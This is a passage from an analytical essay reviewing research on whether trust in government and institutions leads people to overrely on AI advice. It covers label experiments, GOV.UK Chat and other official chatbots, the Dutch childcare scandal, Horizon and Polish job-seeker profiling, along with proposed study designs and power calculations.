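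Italians and Germans reported relying on the AI to about the same extent. On a four-point scale, bankers averaged 2.5 in Italy and 2.6 in Germany, and human resources staff averaged 2.8 and 2.9. The differences were not significant. But reported reliance was not significantly related to how often people followed the advice, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about behaviour.

Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on behaviour. They write in one passage that the discriminatory system's preference for Germans influenced Italian professionals more than German ones, and in the next that it influenced Germans more. The safest reading is that the study establishes no difference between the two countries in how much people follow AI.

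A clear difference between the countries would have been hard to interpret anyway. About 80% of the German professionals had a master's degree or higher, compared with 41% of the Italians. About 29% of the Germans had never used a decision support system at work, compared with 11% of the Italians. Either gap could affect reliance, regardless of what people thought of their governments.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees were few and had volunteered, but their answers suggest that an employee may go along with an AI system because the employer chose it, without trusting the employer or the system. Surveys of trust in government would miss this motive.

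### Culture and automation in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien and colleagues (2018) had people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey work with an automated aid in a simulation, and varied the aid's reliability and the workload. These changes had broadly similar effects in all three countries, but people's initial trust in the aid differed between countries.

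Chien and colleagues attributed the differences to culture, drawing partly on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede. One of his dimensions of culture is power distance, the extent to which people accept that power is unequally shared. Someone can obey officials without trusting them, so power distance is not the same as institutional trust, though the two are easy to confuse. A country where people defer to authority might show a lot of overreliance even if hardly anyone there trusts the government. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its aid could not explain its advice or argue, but confusing power distance with trust would be just as much of a problem in a modern study.

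### A study that could answer the question

In the missing study, researchers would first ask people in many countries how much they trust their parliament, courts, civil service and government. They would separately ask how much people trust AI and other people, and how readily they defer to authority. A week or more later, they would invite the same people to a seemingly unrelated task, as Beck and colleagues did in the United States.

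The task should be equally difficult in every country, so it can't use questions about real benefits, whose rules differ between countries. Participants could instead read a short leaflet from an invented benefit office and answer 20 questions about who has to report what. After each answer, they would see an AI system's advice and answer again. The advice might be wrong on six of the questions. If people's first answers are right 70% of the time, each participant would get wrong advice after a right answer on about four questions. Participants should not learn the correct answers until the end, because they would otherwise start to judge the system by its record.

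To separate individuals from countries, the researchers would split each person's trust into two parts. Let $T_{ij}$ be the institutional trust of person $i$ in country $j$, and $\bar{T}_j$ the average in that country. For the questions on which people started out right and the advice was wrong, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{switch}) = a + b\,(T_{ij} - \bar{T}_j) + B\,\bar{T}_j + u_j + v_{ij}$$

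Here $b$ shows whether people who are more trusting than their compatriots overrely more, and $B$ shows whether people in more trusting countries do. The terms $u_j$ and $v_{ij}$ allow for other differences between countries and between people. In a case like Northland and Southland, $b$ would be positive and $B$ would be zero.

The researchers would then fit the same model to the questions that people first answered wrongly and on which the advice was right, since distrust of institutions can also lead people to reject useful AI, as Irlenbusch notes. If $b$ is positive in both models, people who trust institutions more accept more advice, whether right or wrong, as trust transfer predicts. If it is positive only for right advice, they are better at telling right advice from wrong, as Yamagishi would have expected. If it is negative in both, people who trust institutions less rely more on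 AI, which would support substitution.

Estimating $b$ would be fairly easy. A study with 300 people in each of 30 countries, 9,000 in all, could detect a correlation well below 0.09. Estimating $B$ is much harder, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of countries. The standard approximation gives the smallest correlation between national trust and national overreliance that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

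| Number of countries | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.49 |
| 47 | 0.40 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

An experiment could realistically cover 47 countries, since Gillespie and colleagues surveyed that many. But people in different countries may use a trust scale differently, which would distort national averages but mostly not affect comparisons between people in the same country. Researchers should therefore check their national averages against an established survey with a better sample.

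Even a precise estimate of $B$ would remain a correlation, because nobody can assign people at random to grow up in Denmark or Romania.

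## Experiments that vary who stands behind the advice

Researchers can easily randomize the name attached to a piece of advice. Everyone gets the same answers from the same AI, but some people read that it belongs to a ministry, others that it belongs to a company or a university, and others see no name. If the groups then act differently, the name must be the reason. Huang and colleagues could not isolate the name this way because DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products. A label experiment is therefore the most direct causal test of trust transfer, but most researchers who have run something like it asked people for opinions and gave them no advice to follow.

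### Why prior trust has to change the effect of the label

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice to a large group of people. Half of them trust the benefit office, like Maria, and half distrust it, like Jonas. Some see the office's name on the chatbot, and others see no name. The table shows an invented result.

| | Follow the advice, no name | Follow the advice, office's name | Effect of the name |
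|---|---|---|---|
| People who trust the office | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| People who distrust the office | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 0 |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the name makes no difference. A researcher could also mistake an effect of the name for an effect of trust. If the name raised both groups by 15 points, it would cause overreliance, but trust in the office would have nothing to do with it. People might just assume that somebody checks official text before it goes online.

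So the result to look for is the interaction between the label and prior trust. Let $L$ be 1 if the advice carries the office's name and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be a person's trust in the office, measured beforehand. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{follow wrong advice}) = a + bL + cT + d\,(L \times T)$$

Trust transfer predicts that $d$ is positive. A positive $c$ would be much weaker evidence, since it could come from a general habit of agreeing, and people with that habit agree whatever name they see. (Even $d$ could partly reflect something that goes with trust, such as good past experiences at the office.)

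Testing whether a label affects trusting and distrusting people differently also requires a large sample. If each person gets one piece of wrong advice and about 40% follow it, an experiment needs about 750 people to detect an average label effect of 10 percentage points with 80% power. With the same power, it needs about 3,000 people to detect a 10-point difference in the label's effect between the two groups.

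### Labels and stated trust

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,198 Americans to imagine a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The agency was either their local sheriff's office or the FBI. The tool either predicted where crime would occur or searched case files for police misconduct. All participants read that such systems may make errors and violate privacy.

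People trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Their support for the plan differed by only 0.07 points, a borderline significant difference. They also said they were somewhat more willing to pay taxes and share personal data for the sheriff's tool, but nobody paid or shared anything.

The label's effect depended heavily on party. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI (−0.09), while Republicans trusted the sheriff much more (+0.64). Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so this looks like the interaction that trust transfer predicts, and the gap between the two groups is nearly three times the average effect. But party is a rough substitute for trust, and the comparison by party was exploratory. The experiment also had no condition with an unnamed agency, so we can't tell whether Republicans'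 trust in sheriffs raised their trust in the tool or their distrust of the FBI lowered it. Schiff and colleagues asked participants how they felt about policing agencies, but only after the participants had read about the tool, and used the answers as a control.

Some participants also read that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully, but this made no difference to their answers. This suggests poor calibration, because how well a tool works should depend more on the agency's competence than on whether the agency is local.

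Song and colleagues (2025), in *Trusting Humans or Bots*, measured trust in government itself. They had 318 Chinese adults read a favourable or unfavourable news report about the government, then imagine asking a government website about an agency's office hours, with either a staff member or a government chatbot answering. People in the chatbot group saw more risk and were less willing to use the service than those in the staff group, but trusted it about as much. People who trusted the government more also trusted the service more (standardised coefficient 0.36).

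Since both the official and the chatbot worked for the government, this experiment can only show whether trust in government transfers to a machine as well as it does to a person. Even on that question, the paper's results and discussion conflict. In the statistical model, trust in government raises trust in the service more when a human answers, especially if people see little risk. Yet Song and colleagues write in their discussion that, when risk seems low, people who trust the government prefer the chatbot and people who distrust it prefer the human, which would require the opposite pattern. Another problem is that one of the two questions about risk was whether government services are generally safe and reliable, which is nearly a question about trust in government.

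In Belgium, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest (*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*) tried to raise trust by changing the description of the AI instead of the name. They described three federal projects, which would detect potholes, flag suspicious tax returns and track crowds through their mobile phones. Some people also read about safeguards, such as supervision by independent lawyers, fully explainable decisions or a civil servant who would review every outcome. In two experiments, these safeguards barely changed people's trust in the projects, support for them or willingness to share data.

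People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy were consistently less trusting and less supportive, and those who trusted the government were more willing to share data. One respondent recalled losing benefits because a computer had confused a date of theirs with their mother's. Reading a paragraph about explainable decisions is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that. Because the government backed every project, the experiments can't isolate the effect of its backing.

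Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported from a survey that trust in local government and political leaders transfers to government AI systems. They did not vary who ran the systems, so a general tendency to trust could explain the link.

Outside AI, a Kenyan experiment suggests that a visible partnership doesn't always transfer trust from one partner to the other. Chen et al. (2026), in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, told people that a firm, the government or the two together ran a new online portal for public services, to test whether trust in the firm would pass to the government. Hearing about the partnership did not raise people's trust in government. Trust might still pass from a government to a supplier's chatbot, but the study did not examine this.

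### American and Chinese labels on the same chatbot

Those results all concern what people say about a system. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether the label changes how the system affects people. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds, about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half believed an American company had developed the chatbot, and half believed a Chinese company had. In both groups it was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's stated view.

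Before the debate, people with the "Chinese" chatbot thought it less honest and well-meaning, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but just as competent. After the debate, opinions had moved towards the chatbot's side by about 10 points out of 100 on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Participants who believed the chatbot was Chinese did not argue back more or concede less.

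Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference between the labels of more than about five points, roughly half of the average shift, but a smaller difference remains possible.

The closest measure to prior trust was collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own national group. People who scored high on it changed their minds less, but this was equally true with the American label. Both companies were invented, so nobody could have trusted them beforehand. Neither topic has a correct answer, so the shift in opinion counts as persuasion rather than overreliance.

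Warning labels, unlike a country of origin, tell users directly what is wrong with a system, but they too can lower trust in an AI without much changing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which warnings that an AI tends to flatter its users lowered their trust in it slightly (by at most 0.18 standard deviations) and had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

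Labels might also make people read less carefully, but *Label Over Logic* (2026) does not establish this. In its experiment, people judged comments, some of which contained a logical fallacy. Without a label, they reported slightly less confidence when there was a fallacy (3.79 compared with 3.90). When a label named a human, an AI or both as the comment's author, there was no significant drop. However, the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the labelled and unlabelled groups.

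### Advice in the voice of a health department

Only one of these experiments combined an official label with advice that was sometimes wrong. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers are local women, most with some secondary schooling, who advise families on vaccination, pregnancy and newborn care.

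Each worker saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a question, and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong. The chatbot used one of four voices. One cited the health department's guidelines and displayed its emblem, one was neutral, one gave statistics on what other health workers do, and one told a story about a fellow worker. These counts come from combining the paper's percentages for routine and difficult questions.

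| Voice of the chatbot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Statistics on other workers | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Story about a fellow worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |

Workers followed slightly more of the right advice and far less of the wrong advice when it came in the department's voice rather than a neutral one. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (signal detection sensitivity) rose from about 0.9 to 2.7, and their threshold for accepting advice went from lenient (−0.55) to roughly neutral (0.07). These results contradict trust transfer, which predicts that an official voice lowers the threshold and leaves the ability to judge advice unchanged.

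Several of the workers said that the stiff official style made them slow down and compare the answer with what they knew. One said it reminded her of her training. These comments suggest another explanation, that the label changed the claim itself, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't separate it from the first. In one question, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic against her family's wishes. The neutral chatbot wrongly said to stop persuading the family. The department's version attributed that instruction to the Rajasthan Health Department's guidelines, and a worker who had trained on those guidelines could recognise the attribution as false.

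Maria has had no such training, so if the benefit office's chatbot wrongly cites a rule about small earnings, the citation might make the answer more convincing. The Rajasthan result may therefore apply better to a benefit office's staff than to claimants.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The gap between 8% and 55% is too large to explain by chance alone, but it is based on 58 answers. The voices differed in tone as well as source, so a friendly health department might have produced a different result. There were only five questions at each level of difficulty, and one voice may have given more of the easily spotted errors than another. The paper reports identical regression coefficients for routine and difficult questions, which looks like a mistake, so the raw counts are safer to use.

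The researchers also did not ask how much each worker trusted the health department. They found no significant differences in the results by age, education or experience. In the interviews, some experienced workers were tired of instructions from above, while newer workers were more willing to rely on the department. A larger study could test whether this difference in attitude affects which errors workers accept. In this study, workers followed only two wrong answers that carried the department's label, which is too few to test it.

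### How the conclusion changes when only behaviour counts

The table leaves out the Kenyan portal and the two experiments on warnings and authorship, which did not concern the institution behind an AI system.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Any wrong advice? | Did prior trust change the label's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Sheriff or FBI | Attitudes and stated willingness | No advice | Differed by party |
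| Song and colleagues | Official or chatbot, both from the government | Attitudes and intention | No advice | Unclear, and the sponsor did not vary |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing (survey) | Attitudes | No advice | Not tested |
| Kleizen and colleagues | Safeguards in federal projects | Attitudes and stated willingness | No advice | Sponsor did not vary |
| Liu and colleagues | American or Chinese developer | Change of opinion after a real conversation | No correct answers | No difference by collective narcissism |
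| Wadhwa and colleagues | Health department, fellow workers or neutral | Yes or no to following the advice | About half | Prior trust not measured |

The behavioural evidence does not support the idea that people follow wrong advice because it carries a trusted institution's name. In studies that recorded influence or decisions, a less trusted label did not make a chatbot less persuasive, and an official label was associated with less overreliance. Studies of attitudes, however, suggest that trust in an institution transfers at least partly to its AI.

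It doesn't refute the idea either. Only Wadhwa and colleagues gave people wrong advice, and a strict reader might not count their result as behaviour, because the workers were judging screenshots and no patient's care depended on the answer. None of these researchers measured trust in a real institution, randomly assigned its name to advice and then counted the errors people accepted, so $d$ in the equation above is still unknown.

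### Correct advice from a distrusted body

A label can also do harm by leading people to reject correct advice. Suppose the benefit office's name makes people like Jonas 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer from its chatbot, right or wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, they reject 90 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The label leaves them worse off unless accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

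Once people saw the advice, the experiments found little sign that disliking or doubting its source made them less likely to follow it. The health workers liked the department's chatbot least of the four but rejected only 4 of its 39 correct answers, compared with 4 of 25 from the neutral chatbot. The Americans who doubted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions still moved towards its arguments.

Distrust may do more harm earlier, when people decide whether to ask for advice. Wadhwa and colleagues also showed the workers pairs of chatbots and asked which they preferred. The department's version won 11 of its 61 comparisons, while the one with stories about fellow workers won 53. One worker said the official chatbot felt as if it was checking her instead of helping her. Given the choice, most of the workers would presumably have used the chatbot with the stories, whose mistakes they almost always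 accepted. An experiment that gives everyone the same advice can't measure this effect, because participants can't choose another source.

Jonas might even prefer the office's chatbot to its staff. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Castelo, which suggests that people who see more corruption in government may prefer AI-based services because they expect officials to treat them badly. An experiment that labels advice as coming from a distrusted institution should therefore let people choose between the institution's chatbot, its staff and an independent chatbot before it measures which advice they follow.

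## Evidence from public services that use AI

Several governments now run chatbots that answer real questions under an official name. Their records mostly don't show whether people who trust the state accept more wrong advice, because governments publish how often a chatbot is right and how many people like it, but very little about what users do next. Researchers know more about officials who use automated output to decide other people's cases.

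### GOV.UK Chat and the government's brand

The best-documented chatbot is GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website. It searches the site for passages close in meaning to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes invented answers rarer, but the search can still miss the right page, and the model can misstate what the page says.

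In 2023 the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, invited 1,000 people to try an early version of the site's chatbot. Of the 157 whose survey responses it analysed, nearly 70% found the chatbot's answers useful. But the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires, and a few contained invented facts. According to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024), some users "underestimated or dismissed the inaccuracy risks" because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care.

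This is the most direct evidence of trust transfer in a working public service, but it comes from a single sentence in a blog post. The post does not include the number of these users or whether any of them acted on a wrong answer.

Overreliance may depend on trust in the particular service rather than trust in government. Britons were among the most sceptical about government AI in the OECD's survey, yet the Government Digital Service's own polling shows that people trust GOV.UK highly. Someone can think badly of ministers and still rely on the website to tax a car, and a survey question about parliament would not identify that person as likely to overrely on the chatbot.

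### A separate look, warnings and links

In tests, users took the crown logo as a sign that the chatbot was trustworthy. The designers responded partly by making it look less like the rest of the site. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the use of an avatar, animation, an emoji in the welcome message and the word "experimental". The designers wanted to show users that they were dealing with something new, and to protect the GOV.UK brand from the chatbot's mistakes.

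They found three false beliefs among users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake themselves. Only the belief about GOV.UK has much to do with institutional trust. A person who distrusts every public body could hold the other two, which may be just as dangerous. Beck and colleagues' participants, for instance, missed most of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot.

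Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat worked well enough, so the designers put the warnings in the chat itself as a series of timed messages. Users then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages presented mistakes as a limitation of all generative AI so that users would not see them as a fault of this chatbot in particular.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. The Government Digital Service says this is a lot higher than before, but it asked the question slightly differently in earlier tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Participants who understood that the chatbot could be wrong might still miss its mistakes, as Skitka's students did.

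The other main safeguard is a set of links under each answer. They began as a list that showed the team which pages the system had used, but testers wanted them too. The links had the label "Check this answer" by the time of a trial limited to business questions, described in Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The designers saw users follow the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, but did not publish how often. They also noticed that users treated the linked pages as a sign of credibility. This could undermine the links' purpose, since unopened links can still make an answer look well supported.

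Users can't catch every error by opening the links. The links lead to the pages that the system used, and many of the answers that assessors mark as inaccurate cover only part of a question. Suppose Maria asks about her earnings and gets a correct description of how to report a new job, but not the rule that small, occasional earnings count too. If that rule is on a page that the search missed, everything in the answer will match the pages she opens. As with the silent alarms in Skitka's experiment, the missing rule could lead Maria to make an error of omission even if she checks carefully.

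Checking GOV.UK Chat's answers is left to the user. British departments publish a standard record for each algorithmic tool they use, including an entry on human review. In *GOV.UK Chat*, the record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, that entry describes no official who reads answers before they go out. According to the entry, users can see the source pages, and the department encourages them to verify the information.

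### Larger pilots and the launch in the app

After two larger pilots, GOV.UK Chat launched in the GOV.UK app, quietly on 26 March 2026 and officially on 14 May. The figures come from two 2026 Government Digital Service publications, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* and *Answers in seconds, 24/7*.

| Stage | Users | Questions | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the website | 10,136 | 23,838 | 2.4 |
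| Pilot in the app | 641 | 2,670 | 4.2 |
| App, between the quiet and official launches | over 7,800 | over 15,000 | about 1.9 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. When guidance is limited, the developers prefer a partial answer that acknowledges its limits, or no answer, to a misleading one, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In testing, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

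At those rates, about 1,300 of the answers to the 15,000 questions asked in the seven weeks before the official launch would have fallen short of the standard. Many would have been incomplete but not harmful. However, the three most popular topics were benefits, tax and driving, and an incomplete answer about benefits can cost someone money.

The low number of questions per user also matters. Trust transfer should fade as people get to know a system, but a person who asks two questions barely gets to know it. If 90% of answers are accurate, the chance that both are accurate is

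$$0.9^2 = 0.81$$

So about four in five of these users would never receive an inaccurate answer, and those who did would often find out much later or not at all. People's initial trust in an official chatbot, whether it comes from the brand or elsewhere, may therefore last longer than their trust in a chatbot they use every day.

Satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In the first pilot, nearly 70% of users found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, after years of work on accuracy, the figures were 73% and 64%. The ratings may have changed little because users cannot see most of the errors that the developers removed. Slower answers and higher expectations could also be reasons. The app survey appears to have had only 45 responses, so a real improvement in the ratings could have gone undetected.

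### The missing comparison between users

Government Digital Service says it measured user trust in the pilots, but its account gives no results. Its analysts also followed 4,764 user journeys on the website, which presumably recorded whether people opened the links, but the account gives no figure for that. It reports that people appreciated being able to check answers at source, but not how many acted on a wrong answer or whether people with more trust in government checked less than others.

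Some users said that the chatbot had saved them a phone call. The government hopes for more of this. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the department thinks the tool could handle up to half of the queries to some call centres. But a phone call could have shown Maria that the chatbot was wrong, and a trial that counts every avoided call as a success would include her case.

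The Government Digital Service could make the missing comparison fairly easily. It could ask new users one question about trust in government, then record who opens a source after receiving an answer that assessors later mark as inaccurate. With 1,000 such answers, split evenly between trusting and distrusting users, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference in how often the two groups checked, say 20% versus 28%. At 90% accuracy, assessors would have to score about 10,000 answers to find 1,000 inaccurate ones. They scored 1,084 by hand in the website pilot, so the main obstacle would be the amount of marking.

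### Wrong legal advice from MyCity

New York City added a chatbot for business owners to MyCity, its online portal, in October 2023. In March 2024 reporters from The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that some of its answers would lead a business to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and Eric Adams, then mayor, defended it as a pilot. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would scrap it.

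The reporters tested the chatbot themselves, so their articles show what it got wrong but not how many business owners followed its advice. The only user reaction they described came from an owner who had noticed mistakes and alerted the head of a restaurant trade group. Such complaints are a biased record because an owner who believes a wrong answer about the law on tips has no reason to contact anybody. If trusting owners had been the most likely to be misled, they would also have been the least likely to complain, and the city would have heard mainly from people who had not overrelied.

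Tests of the US government's chatbot on America.gov have the same limit. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor Céline Gounder reported for CBS News that she asked it 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers. The chatbot also raises a problem for measuring trust in its operator. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it contradicted President Trump about the 2020 election after its launch on 29 September, and within days it stopped answering some political questions. A supporter who trusts "the government" because they trust the president may have had less reason than an opponent to believe the chatbot in its first days.

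### Officials who rely on automated output

Maria makes decisions about her own benefit and bears the loss if she is wrong, whereas a caseworker at the benefit office who follows a wrong recommendation makes a mistake with somebody else's money. The caseworker also works for the organisation that bought the system, and a manager may ask why a decision departed from its recommendation. We can therefore learn little about what a caseworker will do from how much Danes or Poles in general trust their government.

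Experiments leave out many of the conditions under which public servants use AI. The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study showed no special deference to algorithms, but they could reject a prediction without any consequences for their jobs.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened in a country usually considered high-trust. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told why an application had scored high. Without that explanation, an official investigating a family cannot really check the score.

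The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits they had long since spent. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. But the authority's risk-scoring model was only one cause. Investigators also pursued parents for using a particular childminding agency. The authority interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019.

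So the scandal is poor evidence that a trusting public overrelies on algorithms. Many of the parents disputed the decisions for years, and they had to repay whether they believed the authority or not. If institutional trust played a part, it was more likely the trust of judges and politicians, who long accepted the tax authority's account over that of the parents. This interpretation is plausible, but there is no comparison with a less trusting country that used the same model under the same law.

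Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced from 1999, was not AI. It sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office treated these figures as proof that the people who ran the branches had stolen money, and British courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases that the Post Office brought. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

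Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which defendants could hardly produce without access to the system's records. This built a form of automation bias into legal procedure. The people who ran the branches were often the first to doubt Horizon's figures, but many made up the shortfalls from their own savings because the Post Office held them liable under their contracts. Anyone who looked only at these payments would have mistaken them for reliance on Horizon.

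Some people at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, knew it had bugs, so simple faith in a computer doesn't explain the Post Office's behaviour either. An organisation can defend a system's output because admitting a fault would be expensive and embarrassing.

### Profiling job seekers in Poland

Only a minority of Poles said they trusted their government in 2014, when the country's job centres started to use a profiling algorithm. The algorithm scored 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person, such as age, disability and interview answers, from 0 to 8 points each, and the total determined which of three profiles the person was put in. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile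 could apply for very few kinds of help.

Designers intended the profile as advice, and caseworkers could change it. In 2014 they changed about 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights organisation Panoptykon. The report attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

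It seems unlikely that the profiles were accurate enough to justify such rare overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on the unemployed were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied their statistical model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions. If even 10% of profiles were wrong, caseworkers openly corrected about 6% of the errors, assuming every change they made was a correction.

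Job-centre caseworkers who accepted an algorithm's recommendations did not necessarily believe them. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the algorithm useless for their everyday work. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance of staff, local management, working conditions and differences in how responsible individual caseworkers felt for the decision.

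Some caseworkers also avoided the algorithm's conclusions without overriding it. For the interview question about the main obstacle to finding work, the caseworker entered whichever of 22 preset answers seemed to fit, and a different choice could change the profile. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted, although for many others the computer's result was final. The 0.58% figure therefore makes staff appear to have followed the algorithm more often than they did, and the official statistics don't show by how much.

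Unemployed people had less choice. In theory they consented to profiling, but Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that anyone who refused lost their unemployed status and therefore their access to public healthcare. Poland's ombudsman applied to the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile (*Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*, 2016). Some unemployed people tried to game the interview. The Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it the next year.

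The Polish case shows that officials can leave automated results unchanged in a country where few people trust the government. It cannot show that trust makes no difference, because caseworkers in a high-trust country might have overridden even fewer profiles, or many more. Polish civil servants may also trust the government more than other Poles do.

### Separating trust from workload and blame

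A simple calculation shows how a caseworker can distrust a system and still follow it. Let $p$ be the caseworker's own estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Let $F$ be the trouble that comes from following a wrong recommendation, $O$ the trouble that comes from overriding a right one, and $t$ the extra work that any override takes. A caseworker who wants to avoid trouble overrides only if

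$$pF > (1-p)\,O + t, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{O + t}{F + O}$$

If both mistakes cause equal trouble and an override takes no extra work, the caseworker overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that a mistaken override causes four times as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, because the manager asks about overrides and never about acceptances, and that the paperwork for an override is half as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance. With $F = 1$, $O = 4$ and $t = 0.5$, the caseworker overrides only when at least 90% sure that the system is wrong. A caseworker who is 70% sure will accept the recommendation.

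Trust in the system affects $p$, and trust in the ministry that built it may too. Managers and rules determine the other three quantities. An override rate combines all four, so two countries could have equally low rates for different reasons. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to ask caseworkers how likely they think each recommendation is to be wrong, and then see which ones they override. In the Polish case, many staff had a low opinion of the tool, which suggests that workload and fear of blame explain much of the low override rate.

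Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably provide it, although lawmakers often assume that a human check will catch a system's errors. Green also warns that agencies and suppliers can use human oversight to shift blame for a bad algorithm onto front-line staff. In the calculation, that would raise $F$ and might lead staff to override more recommendations, but it would not help them recognise which ones are wrong. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, found that new systems also often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities.

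The British Home Office uses one generative AI tool to summarise asylum cases and another to search its policies. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. They found higher error rates in those samples than in the pilot. The caseworkers who decide the claims may catch some of these errors by reading the original interviews. If they read only the summary, that may be because they trust the tool, trust the Home Office or have many other cases waiting. The share of summaries that experts checked doesn't show which reason applies.

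## Trials of friction, feedback and training

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from following wrong AI advice. Several also make people less likely to follow correct advice, so a trial that reports only a fall in overreliance can make an intervention look better than it is. Combining payment for accuracy with immediate feedback has done best at limiting both problems, but it would be hard for a public service to provide. None of the trials set out to test whether people who trust their institutions benefit more or less than others.

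### Answering before seeing the advice

Suppose the benefit office's chatbot asked Maria for her own view of the rule before it replied. She would write that she has to report her earnings, then notice that the chatbot's answer was different. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and planned pauses interrupt snap judgements.

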